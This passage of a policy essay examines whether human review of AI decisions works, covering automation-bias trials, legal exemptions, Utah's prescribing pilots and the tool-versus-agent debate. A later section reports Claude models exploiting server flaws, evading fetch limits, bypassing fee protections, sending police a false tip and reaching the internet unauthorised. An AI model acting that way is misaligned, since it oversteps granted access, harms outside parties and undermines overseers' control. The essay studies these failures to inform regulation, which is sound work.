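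The argument requires only that reviewers catch too few errors to make up for the safeguards that a lighter rule no longer requires of the software's maker or user. Suppose that loan software wrongly refuses 50 of every 1,000 applicants and that clerks catch 15 of those errors. If testing before sale would have led the maker to fix 30 of them, applicants are worse off with the clerks than with the test. Lawmakers rarely know how many errors reviewers catch or how many testing would prevent.

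### Making people think first

The claim that no practical measure works is the hardest of the four to establish, because one good measure would refute it. The best-known candidates are *cognitive forcing functions*, features that make people stop and think before they can accept an answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three forcing designs on people recruited online and analysed the results of 199. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. The table gives the results for picking the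 ingredient.

| Design | Correct on all questions | Correct when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | Not applicable |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong. But people still followed almost half of the wrong suggestions, and they did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people with the forcing designs were correct about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately. The forcing designs seem to have led people to reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

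The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so answering first wasn't significantly better than waiting. But a 30-second wait on each of 300 files would add two and a half hours to a clerk's day.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites one on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, with 373 participants, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. Such people also review files, so a law has to work for them.

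*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports a better result with 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered "what if" questions about changing one of its steps, some did both, and a control group did neither. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the task more demanding. Combining the two exercises may have been ineffective or even harmful. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, though, so an employer that relied on staff opinion could choose the weaker measure.

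### Judging before seeing the output

Asking reviewers for their own answer first is appealing because the software can't influence a judgment they have already made. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that laypeople and physicians both deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming a view.

Less deference doesn't always lead to better decisions, though. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports on 70 US doctors who diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The system analysed each case, compared its analysis with the doctor's and commented on where they disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent, and those who answered first and then revised scored 82 percent. Doctors scored 75 percent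 with conventional resources alone.

The three-point difference could easily be chance, because Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a difference of ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better, by about 9 percent. The AI scored 87 percent by itself, so following it closely was usually a good strategy. The trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so it can't show whether answering first would protect doctors from a poor system. Some protection does seem necessary, because among doctors who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps fell in 8 percent of cases after they saw the AI's analysis, though they rose in 36 percent.

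When the doctor answered first, the AI's output also changed, even though it was supposed to analyse each case independently. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the AI went first. An AI that repeats a doctor's mistake may make the doctor more confident in it. A bank could avoid this problem by hiding the clerk's first answer from the software.

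### Explanations, training, warnings and second reviewers

In five studies with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. This condition is important for the law. Green believes that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible for a forecast of whether someone will repay a loan, but much less so for an income figure, which a clerk can compare with a payslip in a few seconds. A clerk with a good explanation might therefore catch wrong facts fairly reliably and still be unable to tell a good forecast from a bad one.

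Training has not removed the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, trained doctors in Pakistan who received some flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76 percent of cases, compared with 91 percent for those who received none. Because every doctor had been trained, the training may have reduced the damage by an unknown amount. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, recommends that doctors practice with deliberately wrong advice. This would give them experience of catching mistakes, but it is untested as a remedy.

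Warnings can be too general to help. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court let judges at sentencing consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It required a list of concerns about the tool to accompany the score. Green objects that judges get conflicting guidance, because the court also praised such scores as reliable. Judges can't tell from the list which scores to doubt. A warning beside a particular doubtful recommendation is more useful in principle, and has reduced errors in some experiments. But in the experiment with meals, telling people the AI's confidence level when it was unsure made no significant difference.

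A second reviewer helps only if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each of two clerks misses 60 percent of the software's errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 36 percent. If both miss the same errors because they trust the same software, the employer pays a second clerk who catches no additional errors. In Skitka's flight experiment, pairs of students sharing a screen did about as badly as students working alone. That is closer to the second outcome, but the students in each pair weren't working independently.

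None of these trials produced reviewers who caught nearly all the wrong advice, and several measures took extra time or made people reject more good advice. The evidence supports the premise that nobody has found a measure that works reliably across different tasks, but not the stronger premise that no practicable measure can work. Green calls the possibility of improvement an open empirical question and names forcing functions as promising. The evidence therefore casts doubt on a law that simply assumes review will work, without ruling out an exemption for a bank that has tested its own clerks and found that they catch the errors.

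### Legal rules that survive imperfect compliance

Many rules are still sensible even though people often break them. Speed limits, for example, slow some drivers and allow the police to fine others. An exemption is different because it removes one safeguard in return for another. If loan software is exempt from testing because clerks are supposed to check its output, and the clerks don't, applicants are protected by neither testing nor review.

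Contract law offers a closer comparison. A signature generally binds people who haven't read what they signed, since trade would be difficult if anyone could escape a contract by saying they hadn't read it. But lawmakers know that consumers rarely read standard terms, and under EU law an unfair standard term doesn't bind a consumer who signed it. The signature still creates a contract, but the seller remains responsible for offering fair terms.

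Aviation law is similar. The pilot has final authority over the aircraft, but the autopilot must also be certified. Elish notes that highly automated aircraft have made flying much safer. However, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even if pilots tend to handle the takeover badly. Regulators could close this gap by testing pilots and autopilots together, while still leaving final authority with the pilot.

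The premise that a distinction should not rest on a reason that often fails is therefore too broad. Such a distinction can be reasonable if other safeguards remain when the check fails, as in aviation, or if the lighter treatment then ends. Article 22 takes the second approach, because a decision counts as automated if the review wasn't genuine. Its weakness is practical, since an authority first has to find out what the clerk did. The premise applies more strongly to the US exclusion for clinical software, which continues even if doctors stop checking, although they remain liable and the FDA can act later. It applies most strongly to the weapons directive's treatment of targeting software, because the directive requires neither a careful check by the officer nor a senior review of that software.

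### The reward for adding a nominal reviewer

Lighter rules can also make review worse by rewarding the cheapest kind. Reviewing 300 files takes a clerk an hour and 40 minutes at 20 seconds a file, and 25 hours at five minutes a file. If both reviews earn the bank the same exemption, the careless one costs it a fifteenth as much in wages.

Green points out that a literal reading of a restriction on "solely" automated decisions exempts any decision in which a person takes part, which may encourage organisations to add a person who does very little. According to Green, this weakness led Canada's privacy regulator to drop its call for a similar restriction. The literal reading overstates the problem in Europe, where official guidelines and the Amsterdam ruling against Uber reject token reviewers. But organisations still have an incentive to use token reviewers as long as an authority can't easily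 tell them from real ones. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer can't, in practice, exercise independent judgment. Its recommendations include examining whether organisations protect reviewers who disagree.

There is less evidence that organisations add reviewers deliberately to escape the rules. Green identifies an incentive to do so but doesn't count how many organisations have acted on it. The employers that the ICO examined believed that their recruitment software only supported their decisions. They therefore seem to have been mistaken rather than deliberately evasive, but their applicants were no better protected as a result.

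A nominal reviewer can also help an organisation defend its use of software when the software makes a mistake or draws criticism. In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics raised concerns, it described the output as merely a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

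The benefit of adding a token human reviewer depends on the law. There is almost none under the AI Act and EU trading rules, because a person's approval generally doesn't change the classification. A test of whether software materially influenced a decision, as in Colorado's new law, also removes most of the benefit, because a token reviewer doesn't reduce the software's influence.

### When the reviewer makes things worse

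Poor human review can also support the opposite conclusion, that the law should stop requiring human approval where software does better alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that doctors who used a language model performed significantly worse than the model alone. The median score was 92 percent for the model and 74 percent for doctors with conventional resources. The meta-analysis of 106 experiments suggests the same for decisions in general. If a hospital puts a doctor between such a model and its patients to qualify for a lighter rule, the patients may get worse diagnoses under the arrangement that the law treats as safer.

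Requiring approval can do harm in other ways. Judges in several US jurisdictions have often overridden recommendations to release defendants, and Green says these overrides have inflated detention rates.

The strength of this objection depends on the task. Everett and colleagues used the same written cases as Goh and colleagues but gave doctors a system designed for collaboration, and the difference between the doctors' scores and the AI's was no longer significant. The earlier gap may therefore have come from how doctors used the model, in which case better design is an alternative to removing the doctor. Written cases also favour software, because someone has already examined the patient and recorded the relevant facts. And an average score gives no special weight to a rare disastrous error, even though that may be the error a doctor would catch.

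Green partly agrees with the objection, accepting that too much human involvement can make decisions worse when an algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. Screening photographs for diabetic eye disease fits that description fairly well, and the trial of IDx-DR could compare the software's results with specialists' images. A bank that wanted to do without its clerks would find such evidence harder to produce, because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid.

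## Other places to draw the line

If nobody knows how many mistakes a reviewer catches, the reviewer's approval is a weak reason to regulate software lightly. Lawmakers could instead consider how much harm an error does and whether anyone can undo it, how many cases the software handles and how fast, what it has technical access to, or how well reviewers and software perform together in tests. They could also give software more authority in stages as its record grows. Existing rules already use parts of these approaches. For instance, the EU's classes for medical software depend on harm, and trading firms must cap the size of their orders.

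### Severity and reversibility

Legal duties could increase with the harm an error might cause and the difficulty of undoing it, whether a person or the software makes the decision. Software that proposes buildings for an officer to strike would then need thorough testing, because nobody can undo a strike. Software that picks the next song could act by itself with almost no safeguards.

Such a rule works better for deciding how much evidence a system needs than for deciding whether a person should approve each case. A faulty insulin pump can kill its wearer, but it can make up to 288 adjustments a day, too many for a person to approve. Refusing someone 5,000 euros usually does far less harm, and a clerk could easily review the file first.

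The main difficulty is that harm depends on circumstances the software's maker can't see. A refused loan might delay one applicant's new kitchen but cause another to lose their home. Reversibility is also easy to overstate. A bank can reopen an application in minutes, but that only helps if someone notices the mistake while the applicant still needs the money. Lawmakers can avoid judging each case by classifying whole uses, as the AI Act does, but this produces oddities such as stricter rules for a small personal loan than for a company loan of 5 million euros.

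### Speed and number of cases

A rule based on speed and volume deals with harm that builds up before anyone reacts. Suppose a system decides *n* cases a day, gets a share *e* of them wrong, and runs for *t* days before someone notices. If people later put right a share *u* of the errors, the number that remain is

*n* × *t* × *e* × (1 − *u*)

Loan software that handles 2,000 applications a day and gets 5 percent wrong makes 1,000 errors in ten days. If 80 percent of those are corrected, 200 people are left with a wrong result. If a clerk had to approve each case and could manage only 200 a day, that number would fall to 20, even if the clerk checked nothing. Without the clerk, noticing the fault after one day instead of ten would also reduce it to 20. A law could therefore require either a cap on volume or fast monitoring. Knight Capital had neither when its server sent out millions of orders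 in 45 minutes.

Any threshold of this kind misses rare decisions with grave results. A system that proposed one strike a month would stay below it. Counting decisions is also hard, because an AI agent that arranges a holiday might visit 60 web pages to make three bookings, and a regulator could count that as one decision, three or 60. A company could also spread its cases over several systems to keep each below the limit.

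### One model in two settings

Any rule based on a system's type is hard to apply to AI agents. If a clerk pastes a loan application into a chatbot and asks whether the bank should lend, the chatbot only makes a recommendation. If the bank connects the same model to its loan database and email, the model can refuse the application and notify the applicant, even though its developer has changed nothing.

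Even without a formal tool, a model that only writes text becomes part of an acting system once someone writes a script that carries out its output. How much a system does without human approval can also change during a task, when a user tires of approving steps and turns approvals off. Experienced users of Claude Code do this more often than new ones.

A provider who classifies a model before selling it can't know which tools each customer will connect to it. The EU's draft guidelines partly address this by classifying linked agents as a whole, but a customer such as a bank may link them months after the sale. It makes more sense to classify a system by what it can do where it is installed.

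### What the system can reach

A rule based on reach would set duties according to which accounts, databases, machines and money a system can use, and whether it can only read them or also change them. Loan software that can only read applications and save a draft letter would face light duties. Those duties would be stricter if the bank let the software send the letter, and stricter still if it could pay out money. Robinhood's separate account for trading agents already limits reach this way. A regulator could inspect these permissions without judging how attentively a clerk works.

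Events at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, show how hard it is to know what an AI system can actually affect. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed a token or fee requirement that protected data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in the tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact.

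Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions, which barred logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. On a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, the model sent a tip through a form, writing that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area at the time, although the website contained no description.

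Claude submitted a false tip through a live form on 18 July, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later. The police found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. For a rule based on what a model can reach, its reason for submitting the tip matters less than its access to the form. A written instruction leaves that access in place, and the instruction in this case had a gap. Software that blocked every submission would have stopped the tip regardless of the model's intent.

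Such a rule is harder to apply in other cases. Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool on a university's server and couldn't get to it. It found a script that returned any file requested, used it to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands through the flaw. Anyone listing the model's permissions beforehand would probably have written "can open web pages". In practice, it could also exploit weaknesses in other people's servers that the owners may not have known about.

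People can also believe a limit is in place when it is not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth case, and the company later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

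These failures are a reason to test limits on what agents can reach, and perhaps to prefer crude limits. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems with strong containment, and it accepts that alignment training alone isn't enough, at least in the short term. Bot Mutiny reports that its new tools blocked all the described cases in tests. That is encouraging, but the tools' designers knew about those cases, and the next one may be different. Cutting internet access is easier to verify, but it removes much of what makes an agent useful, so a bank or a travel company could hardly adopt it as a general solution.

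Singapore's framework for AI agents, launched on 22 January, combines limits on what agents can do with human approval. It advises organisations to choose suitable uses and restrict each agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists three further measures: points at which a person must approve, technical controls such as testing and lists of permitted services, and training for users. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

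The ministry itself warns that capable agents may increase automation bias, which weakens the approval points. An employee who has to approve 300 payments a day may approve them all without reading them. A limit of 500 dollars on each payment would still work, so it makes sense to set technical limits first and save approvals for the few actions that exceed them.

### Measured performance of reviewers and software together

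Limits on reach don't address the quality of the software's decisions. Green would require public agencies to provide evidence about that quality before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show that research supports its planned human oversight. It would test that oversight in a laboratory before adoption and monitor how staff override the algorithm afterwards. The public would also have to review and approve the agency's case before the algorithm was used.

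Green's proposal would reverse the usual burden of proof. An agency can now point to a reviewer and leave critics to show that the reviewer doesn't help. Under the proposal, an agency couldn't go ahead without evidence that its oversight works.

Green's proposal covers only government, but a similar rule could apply to a bank. The bank would compare the errors made by clerks alone, software alone and the two together on files whose facts an auditor had already established. If the software alone made 50 errors in 1,000 files, the bank could cite its clerks as grounds for a lighter rule if clerks using the software made 20 errors, but not if they made 54. The test could also show that a clerk was unnecessary, which a rule requiring human approval cannot do.

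Detecting a small improvement takes many files. If the bank expects clerks to reduce the error rate from 5 to 4 percent, it would need about 6,700 files with clerks and another 6,700 without them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. At five minutes a file, the clerks would need roughly 560 hours. Having clerks and software work on the same files would reduce the number of files needed, and planting more errors than usual would reduce it further. However, clerks who see many errors may become more watchful than they are in their normal work.

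The more serious problem is that test results go out of date when the supplier updates the model, experienced clerks leave, or the workload doubles. Monitoring overrides would reveal some of these changes but not how many errors clerks had approved, so the agency would also need regular audits. A regulator could make approval expire after a year or after any substantial change to the software, much as trading firms must retest an algorithm after changing it.

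### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is testing software on real patients and reducing doctors' checks in stages. The state's AI office can temporarily lift legal barriers for a company while it gathers data for later policy. The Utah Department of Commerce calls this regulatory mitigation, not endorsement. The office's agreement with the company Doctronic lasts 12 months (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026).

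Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. It checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and sends approved renewals straight to a pharmacy (Fortune, 2026). The pilot covers 30-, 60- and 90-day renewals of 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

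A newer pilot goes further by allowing software from Nolla Health to issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. Since 5 October, the software has been able to choose from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the pilot's stages. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the US law firm Dinsmore, describes the stages of Doctronic's renewal pilot. DevStyler describes those of another renewal pilot, meant partly to ease a shortage of mental health staff.

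| Pilot | When a physician approves before anything is sent | When a physician reviews afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, renewals | First 250 renewals in each class of drug | A random sample of about 10 percent |
| Mental health, renewals | First 250 requests; agreement must exceed 98 percent | Next 1,000 requests; agreement must reach 99 percent |
| Nolla, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Every decision up to the 500th patient, then a weekly sample |

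Doctronic's software moves from recommending prescription renewals to issuing them after the first 250 in a drug class, while its task stays the same. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, a state senator who sponsored the underlying law said the partnership ensures automation "supports, rather than replaces, human judgment". That description fits the first 250 renewals better than later ones, most of which no doctor sees, though a professional originally chose the drug.

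Physician groups objected to letting AI prescribe without a doctor's oversight. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, grants that renewals can look like a modest step but calls the state's approach a flawed playbook for regulation. Introducing the AI in stages still has an advantage over a single test before approval, because the evidence comes from actual patients and, in the first stage, a doctor can catch an error before the prescription reaches a pharmacy.

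The strength of the evidence from the early stages depends on their size. If doctors find no errors in Nolla's first 100 patients, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 500 patients without an error, the upper limit falls to 0.6 percent. In the mental health pilot, software could pass the first stage with four disagreements in 250 requests, and its long-run disagreement rate might still be as high as 3.6 percent.

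Agreement with physicians is also a doubtful measure. Doctronic said before its pilot that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). Physicians can be wrong, and one who sees the recommendation first may go along with it. A careless reviewer would move the software to the next stage faster than a careful one. The state could prevent this by having doctors record their own decisions on a sample of cases before seeing the software's.

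### When to stop or go back

A system that can gain authority should also be able to lose it, but an agreement rate alone is a poor basis for deciding when. Four disagreements in 250 might be about the length of a renewal or about drugs to which the patients had recorded allergies. One dangerous prescription that a competent doctor would have refused should be enough reason to pause the software until someone finds the cause. If the cause could affect other patients, doctors should go back to approving every case.

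Lesser errors need a numerical limit. Suppose a doctor reviews 50 prescriptions a week and the state accepts an error rate of 1 percent. One error in a week is little evidence of a problem. If three or more errors in a week sent the software back a stage, software that stayed at 1 percent would trigger the rule by chance about once in 70 weeks. If the error rate rose to 5 percent, the rule would catch the change within one week 46 percent of the time and within two weeks 71 percent of the time. Reviewing more prescriptions each week would catch the change sooner but cost more.

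Random samples are bad at finding rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 renewals will contain about ten dangerous ones, and a 10 percent sample has about a 35 percent chance of missing all ten. The share of renewals checked also falls as the software gains authority, so the state gets less information just when it needs it most. Reports from pharmacists and patients could catch some of the errors that sampling misses, as could extra reviews of renewals for patients with several conditions or an unusual dose.

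A new model, a longer list of drugs or a different group of patients should restart the stages, since the old record no longer describes the system. A missed weekly review should suspend automatic prescribing, because otherwise a company could avoid bad results by not collecting them. The state, not the company, should decide when it resumes.

Going back to doctor approval is harder in practice than on paper, because by the time a problem appears, the company may have thousands of patients and no doctors available to approve their prescriptions. Patients who depend on a renewal could run out of medicine, which would put pressure on the state to let the software continue. Utah could require each company to keep enough doctors on call to return to the first stage, but that would reduce the savings the pilots are supposed to produce.

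### Do advisers stay advisers?

Staged authority treats advice as a step towards action. An older dispute is about whether AI could remain an adviser permanently. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. His *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* distinguishes "tool" AI from "agent" AI. Both calculate which action would best achieve some result. A tool then presents the calculation to a user, along with alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route that the driver can ignore. He thought very powerful AI might work the same way and so avoid much of the danger the institute feared.

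The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition favours agents. Having a person read and approve each result is slow and expensive, so a firm that removes this step gains an advantage. Gwern also argued that an agent can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing power, so it may outperform a tool AI even at tasks that only require an answer.

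Events since then mostly support Gwern's first argument. Users of coding agents delegate more as they gain experience, and Robinhood's customers can let agents trade for them. Dinsmore reports that a Doctronic renewal costs the patient 4 dollars, which would probably not pay for a doctor to examine every case. But rules can limit what competitors do. Trading firms would save money without order limits, but they have them because regulators impose them on every firm. The argument is therefore strongest where no common authority can impose rules on competitors, such as rival armies. The revised US targeting doctrine reportedly cites adversaries' progress.

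Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, and colleagues revived the case for non-agentic AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They propose a "Scientist AI" with one part that forms theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Karnofsky separated tools from agents by what the software does with its result. Bengio and colleagues instead want a model with no goals of its own, because an AI trained to imitate or please people might acquire goals that influence even its advice.

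Such a model would still need limits on its use. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action was most likely to achieve a goal, have a short program carry out each answer, and report the result back to the model. Together, the model and the program would be an agent, even though the model only answered questions.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the Scientist AI to control other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the action would go ahead only if that probability was below a threshold. The agent might propose thousands of actions an hour, too many for a person to approve, so a program would have to apply the threshold automatically. People would still have to choose the threshold, and one in 1,000 seems cautious for a refund but would be reckless for a drug dose.
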